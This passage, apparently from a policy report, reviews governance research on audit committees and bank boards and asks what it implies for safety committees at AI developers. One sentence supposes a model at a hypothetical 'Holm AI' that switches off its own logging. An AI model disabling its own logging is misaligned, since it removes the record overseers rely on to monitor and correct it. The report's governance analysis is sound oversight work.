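Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, reviewed more than a dozen studies of audit committees and concluded that most did not support the new requirement for full independence. Many found no link between full independence and better results. She fairly criticised Congress for imposing a single structure on thousands of companies without good evidence that it would help. But a study may find no link because it is too small or uses too rough a measure, so her review gives better grounds for doubting the rule than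 for thinking it useless. Prentice and Spence (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, answered that newer research was more favourable to the Act.

### When companies had to change their boards

The new rules allowed a better kind of study. Some companies already complied in 2002, while others had to add outside directors. If the second group then changed in a way that the first did not, the rules are a more plausible cause than the character of the managers. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies that had avoided independent directors may have differed in other ways.

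Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas used this approach in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). On average, adding outsiders made little difference to a company's performance, but performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and got worse at those they found hard to understand. The researchers judged how easy a company was to understand partly by how many financial analysts followed it and how much their forecasts disagreed.

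This is probably the most useful result for AI. Frontier developers are among the hardest companies for an outsider to understand, because the most important facts about them are test results that few people can interpret and that competitors must not see. But the researchers measured profits and share values, and a director who knows too little to improve strategy might still be able to ask whether a model has passed its tests.

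In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2015) studied the same rule change and found that companies that had to make their boards or nominating committees more independent became more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly. An independent nominating committee had this effect even at companies whose boards were already independent. This raises a concern about Anthropic, whose president is to sit on its nominating committee.

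*CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members and Audit Committee Effectiveness* (Carcello, Neal, Palmrose and colleagues, 2011) found that companies with independent and expert audit committees made fewer corrections to their accounts, but only where the chief executive took no part in choosing directors. This is compatible with Guo and Masulis's conclusion, though the evidence is weaker because these companies had chosen their own arrangements. Still, there is no obvious reason why a chief executive's influence over appointments would do less harm at an AI developer.

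### Bank boards before the 2008 crisis

Banks resemble AI developers more than most companies do in that a bank's failure can hurt many people who never owned its shares. Its shareholders may therefore want it to take more risk than is good for everyone else.

In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2012), Erkens, Hung and Matos found that, among 296 financial companies in 30 countries, those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz found in *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012) that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards also did worse, and had not been less risky beforehand. In *Governance and the Financial Crisis* (2012), Adams reported that US banks that took government rescue money had more independent boards than those that didn't.

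The poor share returns at companies with independent boards do not show that those boards made the companies less safe. Erkens and colleagues attribute the losses partly to these companies raising more new capital during the crisis. New shares dilute existing shareholders, but they also help a bank absorb losses and repay depositors. An independent board that raised capital may have been protecting outsiders at the shareholders' expense, which is roughly what people want from a safety committee.

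Minton, Taillard and Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because shareholders stood to gain. If so, expertise helps managers take risks more cleverly unless the experts also have a reason to care about other people's losses.

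Results for risk management inside the banks were more encouraging. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 US bank holding companies on features such as the status and pay of the chief risk officer and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had less exposure to extreme losses and fewer bad loans during it. Because the score combines several features, it can't show how much the committee alone contributed. Banks that were already cautious may also have been more likely both to hire a powerful risk officer and to take less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this but could not rule it out.

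In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that US banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Standard governance measures such as board independence made little difference or were associated with worse results. They too measured financial performance, but their finding agrees with Ellul and Yerramilli's that risk managers need standing of their own.

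### Accidents are too rare to count

None of these methods would work well for AI safety committees, because serious accidents are rare and there are few frontier developers. Suppose a developer without a committee has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and a good committee halves this to 1%, which would be an excellent result. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,300 years of data from companies with a committee and as many from companies without one. With three developers in each group, collecting that data would take more than 750 years.

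Abbott and colleagues found 88 faulty sets of accounts from nine years. The worst accidents at AI developers are much rarer, so a similar study of board safety committees would probably have too few cases.

Averted disasters are also hard to observe, so luck can look the same as good oversight. If Holm AI's two remaining committee members approved the model that switches off its own logging and nothing went wrong, they would look as good as a committee that had insisted on a repair.

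### What could carry over to AI developers

The main finding on audit committees applies only partly to safety committees, because they have no equivalent of accounting standards to follow. An independent safety committee would probably be less willing to hide a known problem, but the studies give little reason to expect it to recognise a new kind of danger.

Klein found that committees with a majority of outsiders did about as well as those made up entirely of outsiders, but this is a poor argument for letting managers onto a safety committee. She studied the quality of accounts over a year, whereas a safety committee of three may have to vote on a single release, and a manager on it would need to persuade only one colleague to win. Abbott and colleagues did find a benefit from full independence, so the accounting evidence doesn't clearly favour a mixed committee.

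The findings about information carry over better, because they depend less on what the company makes. Outsiders do badly when they can't understand the business, and banks did better when risk managers could report directly to the board. A developer's head of safety and its outside evaluators should therefore report directly to the committee and meet it without the chief executive. A reporting line may not be enough, though. The settlement had required Boeing's safety officer to report to Boeing's committee, but the weak safety system persisted.

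Two studies with different methods suggest that a committee loses much of its value when the chief executive helps to choose the directors. The FTC's order against Facebook addresses this by giving the company's nominating committee control over appointments to the privacy committee and removals from it. This is more thorough than any rule now covering an AI developer, except the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic that let a foundation or trust choose directors. A rule for AI developers could copy the order's provisions almost word for word, then add a minimum committee size and a deadline for filling vacancies, which the FTC left out.

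For AI developers, the bank studies are mainly a warning about whom directors serve. They are consistent with the case for barring safety committee members from owning the developer's shares, but they don't prove that a ban would be enough, because the bank directors also owed legal duties to shareholders. Unlike the bank boards, OpenAI's committee must disregard shareholders' financial interests.

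Future researchers could learn more if a law made developers record events that happen more often than disasters. These records could show how many releases each committee delayed, how many problems it missed that evaluators later found, and how long managers took to repair them. Such figures are easy to misread, because a committee that delays nothing may be lazy or may oversee a careful company. But within a few years, six developers could make dozens of releases and evaluators could report hundreds of findings, which would give researchers far more to compare than a handful of accidents.
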